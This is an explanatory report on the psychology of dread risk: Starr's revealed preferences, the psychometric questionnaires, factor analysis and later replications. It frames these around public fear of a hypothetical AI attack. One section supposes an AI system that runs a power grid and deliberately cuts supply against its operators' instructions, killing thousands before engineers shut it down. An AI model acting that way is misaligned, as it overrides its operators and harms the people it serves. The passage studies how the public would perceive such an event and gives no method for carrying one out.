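# Dread risk and public fear of a destructive AI attack

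## What is dread risk, and where did the idea come from?

In the psychology of risk perception, the study of how people judge dangers, dread risk is a quality people see in hazards that seem uncontrollable, could kill a great many people, and provoke gut-level fear. Psychologists in the United States developed the idea in the 1970s while trying to explain why the hazards that alarm people often differ from those that kill them.

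The usual example is that nuclear power often feels less safe than cars, even though cars kill and injure far more people every year. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, had 33 Americans score the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, with the least risky item fixed at 10. Nuclear power scored 64 and motor vehicles scored 50.

By the mid-1970s this was a practical problem for governments. In *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, reported that hostile public opinion had almost halted the development of nuclear power. Some experts thought the technology extraordinarily safe and others vigorously disagreed. If the opponents were right, every new reactor was a catastrophe, and if they were wrong, following their advice might harm society just as much. The paper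 also described the opposite reaction to floods. Natural disasters were costing the United States nearly $10 billion a year, but few people bought insurance against them, even at heavily subsidised rates, and nobody knew why.

### Starr and revealed preference

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the first influential attempt to measure how much risk a society accepts for a given benefit. In the article, which appeared in *Science*, Starr used a method called revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they have already done rather than from what they say. Starr reasoned that society has had a long time to adjust each activity by trial and error, and has reached a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit. If so, recorded death rates and benefits show which trade-offs people find acceptable.

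Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the two assumptions that Starr stated openly. One is that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns of deaths from technology. The other is that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction. Starr then estimated the risks and benefits of a handful of activities, plotted one against the other, and drew three conclusions:

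1. The public will accept risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than from involuntary ones, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.
2. The acceptable risk $R$ grows roughly with the cube of the benefit $B$, so $R \propto B^3$. An activity with twice the benefit may be eight times as deadly.
3. The death rate from disease works as a psychological yardstick. Travel by car spread to nearly everyone as its risk fell to about that level, and Starr took this to be society's judgment of what is tolerable.

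Other writers soon cited Starr's results as if they were laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen reworked the same data and found that it mostly did not support these laws. Part of Starr's evidence for the cube was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But miners are also paid for the work itself. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour of basic pay, the remaining "risk pay" rose roughly in a straight line with the danger. The best-fitting power was 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve was fitted to only three data points, because Starr had given the fourth, natural hazards, no benefit and had placed it arbitrarily on the graph. The two fitted curves also cross, so at some level of benefit the thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risk disappears. With so few points, moving a single one changes the curve, and Otway and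 Cohen did not offer their own exponents as better laws.

The positions of Starr's points also depended heavily on how he estimated benefits. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method, based on the utilities' output, gives about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the whole gap Starr reported.

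Better data would have fixed some of these problems, but other objections apply to the method itself, though Otway and Cohen acknowledge that Starr had put proper caveats on the work. People accept or refuse a risk based on how large they believe it is, while accident statistics measure only how large it was. People in the past also made decisions with poor information, and often for reasons that had little to do with safety. For example, car travel in America grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold, so perhaps more people drove simply because more people could afford a car.

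### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues therefore put Starr's question to people in a questionnaire study published in 1978. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein say that doubts about the many assumptions behind revealed preference led them to this approach, known as expressed preference. It grew into the psychometric paradigm, a research method in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings.

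The answers supported part of Starr's account, since people seemed willing to tolerate more risk from activities they thought highly beneficial. But besides voluntariness, their tolerance also seemed to depend on familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe, how fairly the risk was distributed, and how well people understood it. People also said that the current risks of most activities were unacceptably high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's starting assumption that society has already found the balance it wants between risk and benefit.

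The questionnaires also showed that experts and laypeople used the word "risk" differently. Experts' judgments of risk closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths. Laypeople could also estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgments of risk differed from their own estimates because they also considered factors such as catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations. Researchers therefore use a separate term, perceived risk, for how risky people judge a hazard to be, as opposed to an estimate of its deaths or damage. A layperson who knows that few people die from nuclear power and still calls it very risky is not necessarily mistaken about the facts.

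Expressed preference also has a weakness, because people don't have to act on the answers they give. Otway and Cohen criticized Starr, but they credited revealed preference with using decisions that people had really made outside the laboratory. Ratings show what people feel and say they want, but not whether they will pay for it, vote for it or change their habits.

### The two dimensions

The qualities that people see in hazards tend to be correlated. Hazards that seem voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well understood, while those that seem to threaten future generations also tend to seem potentially catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions, has usually reduced the full set of qualities to two dimensions.

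Dread risk is the dimension that groups hazards seen as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risk groups hazards seen as new, delayed in effect, and poorly understood by science or by those exposed. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, the 1978 paper called its two factors "technological risk" and "severity", and the names "dread risk" and "unknown risk" became familiar through later work. The makeup of the factors also changed slightly, as involuntariness and lack of control went mainly with the unknown dimension in 1978 but mainly with dread in later studies.

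Since the dimensions are independent, a hazard can be high on both, low on both, or high on just one. The table gives an everyday example of each combination. The ratings are averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the 75 Americans Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed in 2013. "High" and "low" are relative to the 30 items on the list.

| Hazard | Dread risk | Unknown risk | Dreaded at gut level | Kills many at once | Harm is delayed | Unknown to those exposed |
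|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | high | high | 3.67 | 3.81 | 5.23 | 4.41 |
| Commercial aviation | high | low | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| Food colouring | low | high | 2.06 | 2.56 | 5.65 | 5.04 |
| Bicycles | low | low | 1.61 | 2.33 | 3.14 | 2.22 |
| Average of all 30 | | | 2.84 | 3.19 | 3.59 | 2.99 |

People dread plane crashes but don't find them mysterious, whereas they are unsure what food colouring does to them over the years but don't dread it much. Nuclear power was the outlier in the 1978 study because it rated very high on both dread and unknown risk. In the 2013 ratings, it still evoked more gut-level dread than anything else on the list, at 5.28, but it had dropped to tenth place on unknown risk.

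### A second meaning of "dread risk"

Some authors use "dread risk" to mean a kind of event. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studied how Americans changed their travel after the attacks of September 11, 2001, defines a dread risk in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) as a low-probability, high-damage event in which many people die at one point in time. A 2004 article, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, gives nearly the same definition. In this sense an event either is a dread risk or is not, whereas Slovic treats dread risk as a matter of degree, so any hazard can be rated on it, including ordinary ones.

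The two senses overlap for a case like September 11, but they can differ for other risks. Gigerenzer notes that preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals but were not a dread risk, because the deaths came one by one. Few people would avoid hospitals even after learning the figure. Yet surgery scored 4.58 for gut-level dread in the 2013 survey, slightly above commercial aviation. Railways, by contrast, were rated as quite likely to kill many people at once (5.08), but people still regarded them calmly (2.47). A rare and deadly train crash would therefore meet Gigerenzer's definition, even though railways evoke less gut-level dread than the average item in the survey.

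It is also partly circular to explain people's fear of a hazard by its high score on Slovic's dimension, because one of the scales behind that dimension asks them directly whether they dread the hazard. Gigerenzer defines dread risk only by how rare and how deadly the event is, so the fear still has to be explained. He considers three explanations: humans may have evolved to fear the sudden loss of many members of a small band, they may lack information about everyday risks, or they may fear what they cannot control. He thinks that none of these is enough alone. A car passenger, for instance, has very little control but typically feels very little fear.

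From here on, "dread risk" means Slovic's dimension unless Gigerenzer's name is beside it.

### A destructive AI attack, and what people would be rating

In this report, a destructive AI attack is an event in which an AI system deliberately causes mass death or destruction against its operators' wishes and is then stopped. No such attack has occurred as of December 2026.

The definition excludes a terrorist using an AI system to plan a bombing, since the system is doing what its operator wants. It also excludes a fatal malfunction, because the harm must be something the system was aiming at or chose as a means. Because the definition requires that people stop the system, it excludes human extinction or a permanent takeover, after which there might be no public free to demand anything. In a hypothetical case that fits the definition, an AI system that balances a regional power grid cuts the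 supply in midwinter against the utility's instructions, and several thousand people die before engineers shut it down on the third day.

An event like that would almost by definition count as a dread risk in Gigerenzer's sense, as long as such attacks stayed rare. Whether it would also rank high in Slovic's sense depends on how people would rate it, and they could be rating any of three different things that are easy to confuse.

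One thing people can rate is AI as a technology today, including chatbots, medical software and whatever else they associate with the term, along with its benefits. Researchers can collect these ratings now. Another is the attack as an event, with a death toll and an apparent intention behind it. People can rate events as well as technologies. Slovic and colleagues report that the dimensions hardly changed when researchers split nuclear power into narrower items such as uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents. But people may rate a technology differently from an event that involves it, and may not even see the two as the same sort of thing. When Amos Tversky and Eric Johnson asked people to judge directly how similar hazards were, homicide was grouped with war and terrorism, despite having a very different profile on the rating scales. People might likewise group an AI attack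 with acts of violence while still thinking of AI in general as a technology.

The last is AI as a technology after an attack. It would include many of the same products, run by the same companies, but people would rate them with the attack in mind. Their opinion of AI might change a great deal, or they might blame only the system and operator involved. Researchers could not infer which from a high rating for the attack. Demands for regulation depend heavily on how people rate the technology afterward, because the attack would be over and any new law would have to apply to the technology. Until an attack happens, researchers can only ask people to imagine one.

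## How do researchers measure dread?

Psychologists measure dread with long questionnaires, and many still use the one Fischhoff and his colleagues wrote for the 1978 study, or a similar one. The 76 participants in that study were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber quote the original description of the League as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group", so the participants were not typical Americans.

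The questionnaire listed 30 activities and technologies. Six were ways of travelling (bicycles, motorcycles, motor vehicles, railways, airliners and small private aircraft), five were sports (skiing, swimming, hunting, mountain climbing, and school and college football), and three were jobs (police work, fire fighting and large construction). Five were medical (surgery, X-rays, vaccinations, prescription antibiotics and contraceptives). The rest were alcohol, smoking, food colouring, food preservatives, spray cans, pesticides, home appliances, power mowers, handguns, electric power and nuclear power.

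Everything on the list offers somebody a benefit, which suited a study designed to respond to Starr. The list includes no earthquakes, diseases or wars, and few of its items involve anyone intending harm.

### Ranking and rating the risks

Some participants judged only the risks of the 30 items, and the others judged only the benefits. The researchers asked the risk group to consider the risk of dying from each item, including deaths that are easy to forget. For electricity, that meant considering the danger to coal miners as well as electrocutions at home. They asked the benefit group to consider jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and to ignore drawbacks such as drownings when judging swimming.

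Each participant put the 30 items in order by arranging index cards, then gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others against it. A rating of 200 meant an item was 20 times as risky as the least risky one. The scale had no upper limit. In 1978 the highest average rating was 250 for risk and 274 for benefit.

These numbers are only relative. Each person gave a 10 to the item they considered least risky, so if one person chose home appliances and another chose vaccinations, a rating of 40 from each might not mean the same amount of danger. Participants read in the instructions that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", but that it was similar to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, where people also have to decide without all the facts.

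### The risk-adjustment factor

All the participants then said whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. "Acceptable" meant the level at which more safety would no longer justify restricting or changing the activity, for instance by lowering speed limits or making a drug weaker. According to the instructions, an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as a law to restrict the activity. Anyone who rated a risk too high was therefore endorsing some kind of intervention.

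Those who chose "too risky" also wrote down how many times safer the activity would have to be, a number called the risk-adjustment factor. If someone thinks motorcycles would be acceptable if they were three times safer, the factor is 3. The factor is 1 if the present risk is acceptable, and 1/2 if the activity could be twice as risky and still be acceptable.

Researchers average these factors across people with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ answers together and takes the $n$th root. This keeps one extreme answer from swamping the rest. Suppose two people answer 1 and a third answers 1,000. The ordinary average is 334, but the geometric mean is 10. They then calculate the acceptable level of risk for each item:

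$$\text{acceptable risk} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{risk-adjustment factor}}$$

If motorcycles had an average risk rating of 60 and a factor of 3, their acceptable risk would be 20.

In 1978, half of the judgments were that the item should be safer, 40 percent were that its risk was acceptable, and 10 percent were that it could be riskier. The perceived risks of the 30 items were only weakly related to their perceived benefits, and people were only modestly inclined to accept more risk from more beneficial activities. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit was 0.42 among people who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, through 0, when they have no linear relationship, to 1, when they move together perfectly. Squaring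 it gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 18 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second.

### The nine characteristics

In the last part, each participant rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales, giving 270 ratings. They rated every item on one scale before moving to the next.

| Characteristic | What participants judge | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|---|
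| Voluntariness | Whether people take on the risk by choice | voluntary | involuntary |
| Immediacy | Whether death or injury comes at once or later | immediate | delayed |
| Known to those exposed | How precisely the people at risk know the risk | known precisely | not known |
| Known to science | How precisely scientists know the risk | known precisely | not known |
| Control | Whether your own skill or diligence can prevent death or serious injury | uncontrollable | controllable |
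| Newness | Whether the risk is novel or familiar | new | old |
| Chronic or catastrophic | Whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once | chronic | catastrophic |
| Common or dread | Whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it at gut level | common | dread |
| Severity | How likely a mishap or illness is to be fatal | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

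The wording of the scales affects what the ratings mean. Only one scale mentions dread, and raters use it to judge how "people" feel about a risk, so someone who isn't afraid of nuclear power can still give it a 7 because other people are. The scale also combines two ideas, since one end describes risks that people have learned to live with and the other describes gut-level fear. It has no obvious place for a new risk that people haven't had time to get used to but don't dread either.

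The control scale measures personal control. An airline passenger can do almost nothing to prevent a crash, so flying should seem uncontrollable even to someone who fully trusts the pilots, engineers and regulators. The catastrophic scale measures whether a risk kills people one at a time or many at once, regardless of the total. Smoking can therefore kill far more people than flying and still be rated as chronic.

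### Ratings compared with death tolls

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) compared risk ratings with the best technical estimates of annual deaths to see how far experts and laypeople differ in what they mean by "risk". The ratings came from League members, students, members of a local service club called the Active Club, and experts. The researchers found death estimates for 25 of the 30 items, and food colouring was one of the five without. The estimates varied in quality. Those for commercial aviation and handguns came from counts of known victims, but those for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants depended on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood.

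The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, but laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately, even though the instructions had asked them to consider the risk of dying. The three lay groups agreed about many items. They all thought motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns were very risky, and thought vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football were fairly safe. But they disagreed about nuclear power. League members and students ranked it as the greatest risk, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The Active Club also thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the other groups did.

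The experts rated nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than laypeople did, and electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as more risky. Dread may not explain all of these differences. Some may have appeared because laypeople were thinking about the danger to each participant and experts about the total number of deaths. Mountain climbing, for example, is very dangerous for each climber but kills few people in total because few people climb, whereas many people swim. But that explanation doesn't work for nuclear power, because the estimated risk to each person living near a reactor was also small.

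### The disaster multiplier

What people thought could happen in a disastrous year seems to explain most of their fear of nuclear power. Participants estimated how many people each item kills in an average year, and then how many times higher the toll would be if the next year were disastrous. *Rating the Risks* calls this multiple the disaster multiplier. For example, someone who expects 20 deaths from nuclear power in an average year and gives a multiplier of 1,000 expects 20,000 deaths in a disastrous year.

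Almost 40 percent of the participants expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than 25 percent expected at least 100,000. The three psychologists contrasted these answers with the Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of American reactors from the same decade. The study estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. With 100 reactors running, it put the odds against such an accident in the next year at about 2,000,000 to 1.

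The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable. Prompt deaths exclude people who die of cancer years later, and the participants may well have counted those deaths. The question also told participants to suppose a disastrous year, so their answers show how bad they thought a disaster would be but not how likely. A person could agree with the odds in the Reactor Safety Study and still expect 100,000 deaths if a disaster happened.

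Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. It could not explain the gaps for most other items, such as power mowers, because few of the 30 could plausibly cause a disaster. To explain those gaps, the researchers turned to the nine characteristics.

Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. People thought its risks were involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They rated X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, and non-nuclear electric power as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic, less dreaded and less likely to kill when something goes wrong than nuclear power. A general fear of radiation or of large power companies would not easily explain that pattern.

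Across all 30 items in the 1978 data, laypeople's risk ratings were most closely linked to dread and severity. Fox-Glassman and Weber report correlations with a strength of 0.64 for dread and 0.67 for severity, and no significant correlation for any of the other seven characteristics. *Rating the Risks* combined dread and severity with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Together, these predicted the risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly, though this partly reflects consistency, since the same people supplied both the ratings and the predictors.

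The experts' risk ratings had no relationship with any of the nine characteristics. Yet their average ratings of the hazards on those characteristics were close to those of the lay groups. They agreed, for example, that nuclear power is a dreaded technology, but they didn't count dread as part of its risk.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers begin a factor analysis by averaging the answers across participants. For the 1978 study, this produces a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each characteristic.

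Averaging people's judgments hides how much they disagree. One measure of agreement runs from 0, when people's rankings have nothing in common, to 1, when the rankings are identical. In 1978 it was between 0.4 and 0.6 for most of the nine characteristics. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averaged data can also make each person's judgments look more consistent than they are. The finished map shows how hazards differ in the average view, which may not quite match any single participant's view.

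Researchers then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. If two columns rise and fall together, a single column can replace both with little loss of information. The invented table below has five hazards and two scales.

| Invented hazard | Kills many at once | Dread | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ferry | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chemical plant | 5 | 7 | 6 |
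| Dam | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The correlation between the two scales is 0.8. The combined score is their average, and it keeps 90 percent of the variation in the original columns. The missing 10 percent is the difference between the chemical plant, which people dread more, and the dam, which would kill more people at once, so both now have a combined score of 6.

The combined score is called a factor, and a scale's correlation with the factor is called its loading. Both scales in this example have a loading of about 0.95. The factor captures nearly everything a scale measures when the loading is near 1 or −1, and almost none of it when the loading is near 0.

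Suppose people also rate how delayed the harm is. They give the chemical plant a high rating because it may poison people slowly, and the dam a low one because a burst dam drowns people within hours. The combined score is 6 for both, so it doesn't capture this difference. Researchers need a second factor, which gives each hazard two scores that can serve as its coordinates on a map.

With nine scales the idea is the same, but a computer has to find the weights. It first puts the scales on a common footing by subtracting each scale's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. If $z_{ij}$ is the resulting rating of hazard $i$ on scale $j$, the hazard's score on a factor is

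$$F_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_9 z_{i9}$$

In the version of the method called principal components analysis, the computer calculates the weights $w_1$ to $w_9$ that spread the hazards' scores out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. (Without that limit, larger weights would always increase the spread.) It then finds another set of weights that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and gives scores that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

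### The factors in the 1978 data

These are the loadings on the two factors of the 1978 study, technological risk and severity:

| Scale (high end) | Technological risk | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 |
| Not known to science | 0.88 | −0.28 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 |
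| Dread | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 |

Control and newness have minus signs because 7 is the reassuring end of those two scales, so an old, controllable hazard gets a low score for technological risk.

The technological risk factor accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the nine scales and the severity factor for 21 percent, so two scores per hazard captured about 80 percent of the variation. But the factors don't cleanly separate dread from the other qualities. The dread and catastrophic scales both load slightly more heavily on technological risk than on severity. The 1978 technological risk factor was close to a general measure of how many bad qualities a hazard had, apart from deadliness.

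In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein added varimax rotation, which turns the axes of the map so that, as far as possible, each scale has a high loading on one factor and a low loading on the other. The hazards keep their positions relative to one another. After the rotation, the researchers found two factors that looked the same for League members, students, the Active Club and the experts.

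Researchers look at which scales have high loadings on a factor and choose a name that seems to fit, so the label "dread risk" is an interpretation. The factor also covers more than fear, since a hazard can score high largely because it is deadly and can kill many people at once.

### The larger map of 1987

The best-known version of the map appeared in the journal *Science*. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, placed 81 hazards on it, using ratings on 18 characteristics. The two main factors were dread risk and unknown risk, and this is what the low and high ends of each axis stood for:

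| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Dread risk | controllable | uncontrollable |
| | not dreaded | dreaded |
| | not fatal | fatal |
| | fairly distributed | unfairly distributed |
| | kills individuals | catastrophic |
| | low risk to future generations | high risk to future generations |
| | easily reduced | not easily reduced |
| | decreasing | increasing |
| | voluntary | involuntary |
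| Unknown risk | observable | not observable |
| | known to those exposed | unknown to those exposed |
| | immediate effect | delayed effect |
| | old | new |
| | known to science | unknown to science |

Slovic and colleagues report that several studies also found a third factor, which reflected how many people are exposed to the risk. It has received much less attention than the other two, perhaps because a two-dimensional map can show only two factors.

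The dread axis combines many qualities, so a hazard can score high on it without having all of them. A hazard that people take on voluntarily might still score high if it is deadly, uncontrollable and getting worse. The score is a useful summary, but two hazards with the same score may frighten people for different reasons.

A score also depends on the other hazards in the study, because researchers measure each rating from the average of the list. A hazard rated 5 for dread would look extreme on a list of household products with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, because it would be two standard deviations above the average. The same hazard would look ordinary on a list of wars and epidemics with an average of 5. To find out whether a new hazard is an extreme dread risk, researchers therefore have to ask people to rate it alongside familiar ones.

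The choice of scales matters just as much, because factor analysis can only group the scales already in the questionnaire. The 1978 scales did not cover fairness or future generations, so neither could appear in the factors until researchers added questions about them. None of the characteristics in either table covers whether someone meant to cause the harm, which may be one reason homicide was rated so differently from war and terrorism.

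Some researchers, such as Tversky and Johnson, have people compare hazards directly instead of rating them on supplied scales. Participants say how similar two hazards are overall, and a computer arranges the hazards so that similar ones are close together. Slovic and colleagues report that this sometimes produces a two-dimensional map much like the one from ratings and sometimes a quite different one. A weakness of this method is that people may notice similarities that have nothing to do with danger. In one study, they judged nuclear and non-nuclear electric power to be quite similar, perhaps just because both produce power.

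## Does the two-dimensional map hold up?

The map of dread and unknown risk was based on studies of small groups of Americans in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers have since repeated the work with new participants, newer hazards and much longer lists of hazards, and the dread dimension has held up better than the unknown one. Critics have argued that the map explains less about individual people than its inventors claimed, and that it leaves out important reasons for fear.

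### The 1978 questionnaire, 35 years later

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the 1978 questionnaire, with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording, to 83 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant received $3 for about 90 minutes of work. The researchers dropped eight people who had clearly not read the instructions. That left 75, of whom 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits. The group was more varied than the League of Women Voters, though it also leaned left. Democrats made up 52 percent of it, compared with 31 percent of the country.

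The order of the hazards had hardly changed. The correlation between the 1978 and 2013 rankings was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were still near the top for risk, and food colouring, home appliances and vaccinations were still near the bottom.

The ratings also still reduced to two factors, which together captured 84 percent of the variation in the nine scales. A third factor would have added only 6 percent. These are the 2013 loadings:

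| Scale (high end) | Unknown risk | Dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dread | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In 1978 the dread and catastrophic scales loaded on both factors, but in 2013 they loaded almost entirely on dread risk. The control scale had also moved to dread risk, and involuntariness was split evenly between the two factors. The dread factor's share of the variation rose from 21 to 37 percent, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59 to 47 percent. Both samples were too small for a proper statistical comparison, so Fox-Glassman and Weber treat these shifts as rough impressions.

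The averages suggest that hazards can become familiar without becoming less frightening. Across the 30 items, the average rating for gut-level dread was 2.85 in 1978 and 2.84 in 2013, while the averages fell from 3.78 to 2.99 for "not known to those exposed" and from 2.98 to 2.40 for "not known to science". Differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of the decline, but one would also expect it after 35 more years of research and experience.

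Nuclear power's fall to tenth place on unknown risk seems to be the clearest case, but part of the fall may come from a change in how the ratings combined into the factor score. Being dreaded and catastrophic raised a hazard's score in 1978, but in 2013 both lowered it slightly and being deadly lowered it a lot. Nuclear power rates very high on all three, so its score would probably have dropped even if opinions of how well people understand it had not changed. Participants in 2013 still rated it as the newest risk on the list.

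### Why the unknown hazards seemed less risky

In the usual summary of the map, dread and mystery both raise perceived risk. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, describe early findings that people saw high risk in hazards that were high on both dimensions, such as nuclear power, lasers and herbicides.

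The 2013 data support only half of this. Fox-Glassman and Weber used regression, a method that estimates how much each predictor contributes while the others stay fixed. If $D$ is a hazard's score on dread risk and $U$ is its score on unknown risk, with the average hazard at zero on both, their result was

$$\text{perceived risk} \approx 35.3 + 4.36\,D - 4.48\,U$$

This equation accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in perceived risk. It predicts a perceived risk of 39.7 for a hazard one point above average on dread and 30.8 for a hazard one point above average on unknown risk. If two hazards are equally dreaded, people tend to think the one that scores higher on unknown risk is safer.

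The list of items probably explains much of this result. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, at 77, and thought that people exposed to them knew the danger very well (1.78, where 1 is "known precisely"). Smoking was similar, with a risk of 56 and a rating of 1.79. Food colouring was rated 5.04 for being unknown, but its risk was only 17. Obscure items were generally less deadly than familiar ones, which is why the fatality scale loads at −0.70 on the unknown factor. A high score on that factor partly means that a hazard is unlikely to kill anyone, and the instructions had asked participants to consider the risk of dying. The list has almost no hazards that are both obscure and very deadly, so the result is weak evidence about them.

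The scales that make up the unknown factor may also have opposite effects on perceived risk, which a single score would hide. When Fox-Glassman and Weber replaced the two factors with the nine separate scales, each step towards "new" raised perceived risk by 14.4 points, but each step towards "not known to those exposed" lowered it by 17.3. Because newer hazards also tend to be less well known, and there are only 30 items, the model cannot separate the two effects precisely.

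Novelty appears to matter less in older data. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings that Slovic and his colleagues had collected from 175 people. They kept 84 products, technologies and activities and left out items such as terrorism and warfare, which risk managers do not usually handle. Newness predicted both dread and perceived risk on its own, but it predicted neither once they accounted for other qualities, such as the threat to future generations.

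People may also mean different things when they call a risk unknown. Marris and colleagues interviewed 131 residents of Norwich, England, about 13 hazards ranging from sunbathing to war, and then held focus groups. On average, residents gave higher risk ratings to hazards that were well known to the people exposed. In the focus groups, some explained that "ignorance is bliss until you know about it". But people in the same groups also said they worried more when they knew too little to protect themselves. And many suspected that governments and companies were hiding the facts, which made a risk seem worse. All three attitudes came up in every group, and participants seemed to hold them at the same time, but the questionnaire had only one scale to cover them.

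### Newer hazards and a much longer list

Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the old list so that they could compare the results, but Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) changed it in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*. They asked 382 people online about 24 activities and technologies, including nine new ones connected with current concerns such as global warming and fake news. When they averaged the answers, they again found dread risk and unknown risk, so the pattern does not depend on hazards from the 1970s. But when they analysed individuals' answers, they found only modest support for the two factors.

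A far larger test gave a less tidy result. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) created the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. They started with 10,351 nouns and verbs, rather than choosing hazards by hand, and used human voters and language software to pick out those that could plausibly be risks. In one group, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 of the items were. In another, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine characteristics.

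Two components (the equivalent of factors in this kind of analysis) accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in the nine scales, much as in the smaller studies, but the first component alone accounted for most of this. It combined dread, deadliness and similar qualities, and its correlation with perceived risk was 0.82, so the two share about two thirds of their variation. The second component explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The scales that should make up unknown risk also did not group together on it, because newness and being unknown were related at least as strongly to the first component.

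A map of these 1,004 risks would have one long axis, running roughly from harmless to terrible, and several short ones. The original list may have made the unknown axis look more important than it is, because many of its 30 useful activities and technologies were either familiar and quickly fatal or obscure and slow to do harm. A list of ordinary nouns and verbs contains more varied dangers.

The nine scales nevertheless predicted perceived risk very well. Hussain and colleagues fitted a model to nine tenths of the items, used it to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this many times with different splits. The model explained 81.8 percent of the variation in perceived risk among the held-out items. This is better evidence than a close fit to the data used to build the model, because a model with many predictors can fit its own data partly by chance. Different people rated the risks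 and the characteristics, so the fit cannot come from participants keeping their own answers consistent.

### What the averages hide

The 81.8 percent describes average ratings, as do nearly all the impressive figures in this field, and averages can hide sharp disagreement. In Norwich, 41 people thought the risk of accidents in the home was voluntary and 38 thought it was involuntary. The average rating was 3.0 on a five-point scale, which could be mistaken for a mild consensus.

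Averages can also make two qualities seem more closely linked than they are in most people's minds. Across 13 hazards, Marris and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between average ratings of how unfair and how unacceptable the risks were. But when they compared individuals' ratings of each hazard separately, they found that people who rated it more unfair tended to rate it less acceptable for only four of the 13.

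A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone shares some sense of how bad each hazard is, and this sense affects their ratings of both dread and risk. Each answer also includes a personal deviation, caused by mood, experience or a different reading of the question, that is unrelated to any other answer. Let $H$ be the variance of the shared sense across hazards, $E$ the variance of the personal deviations, and $n$ the number of people. The correlation between average dread and average risk is then

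$$r = \frac{H}{H + E/n}$$

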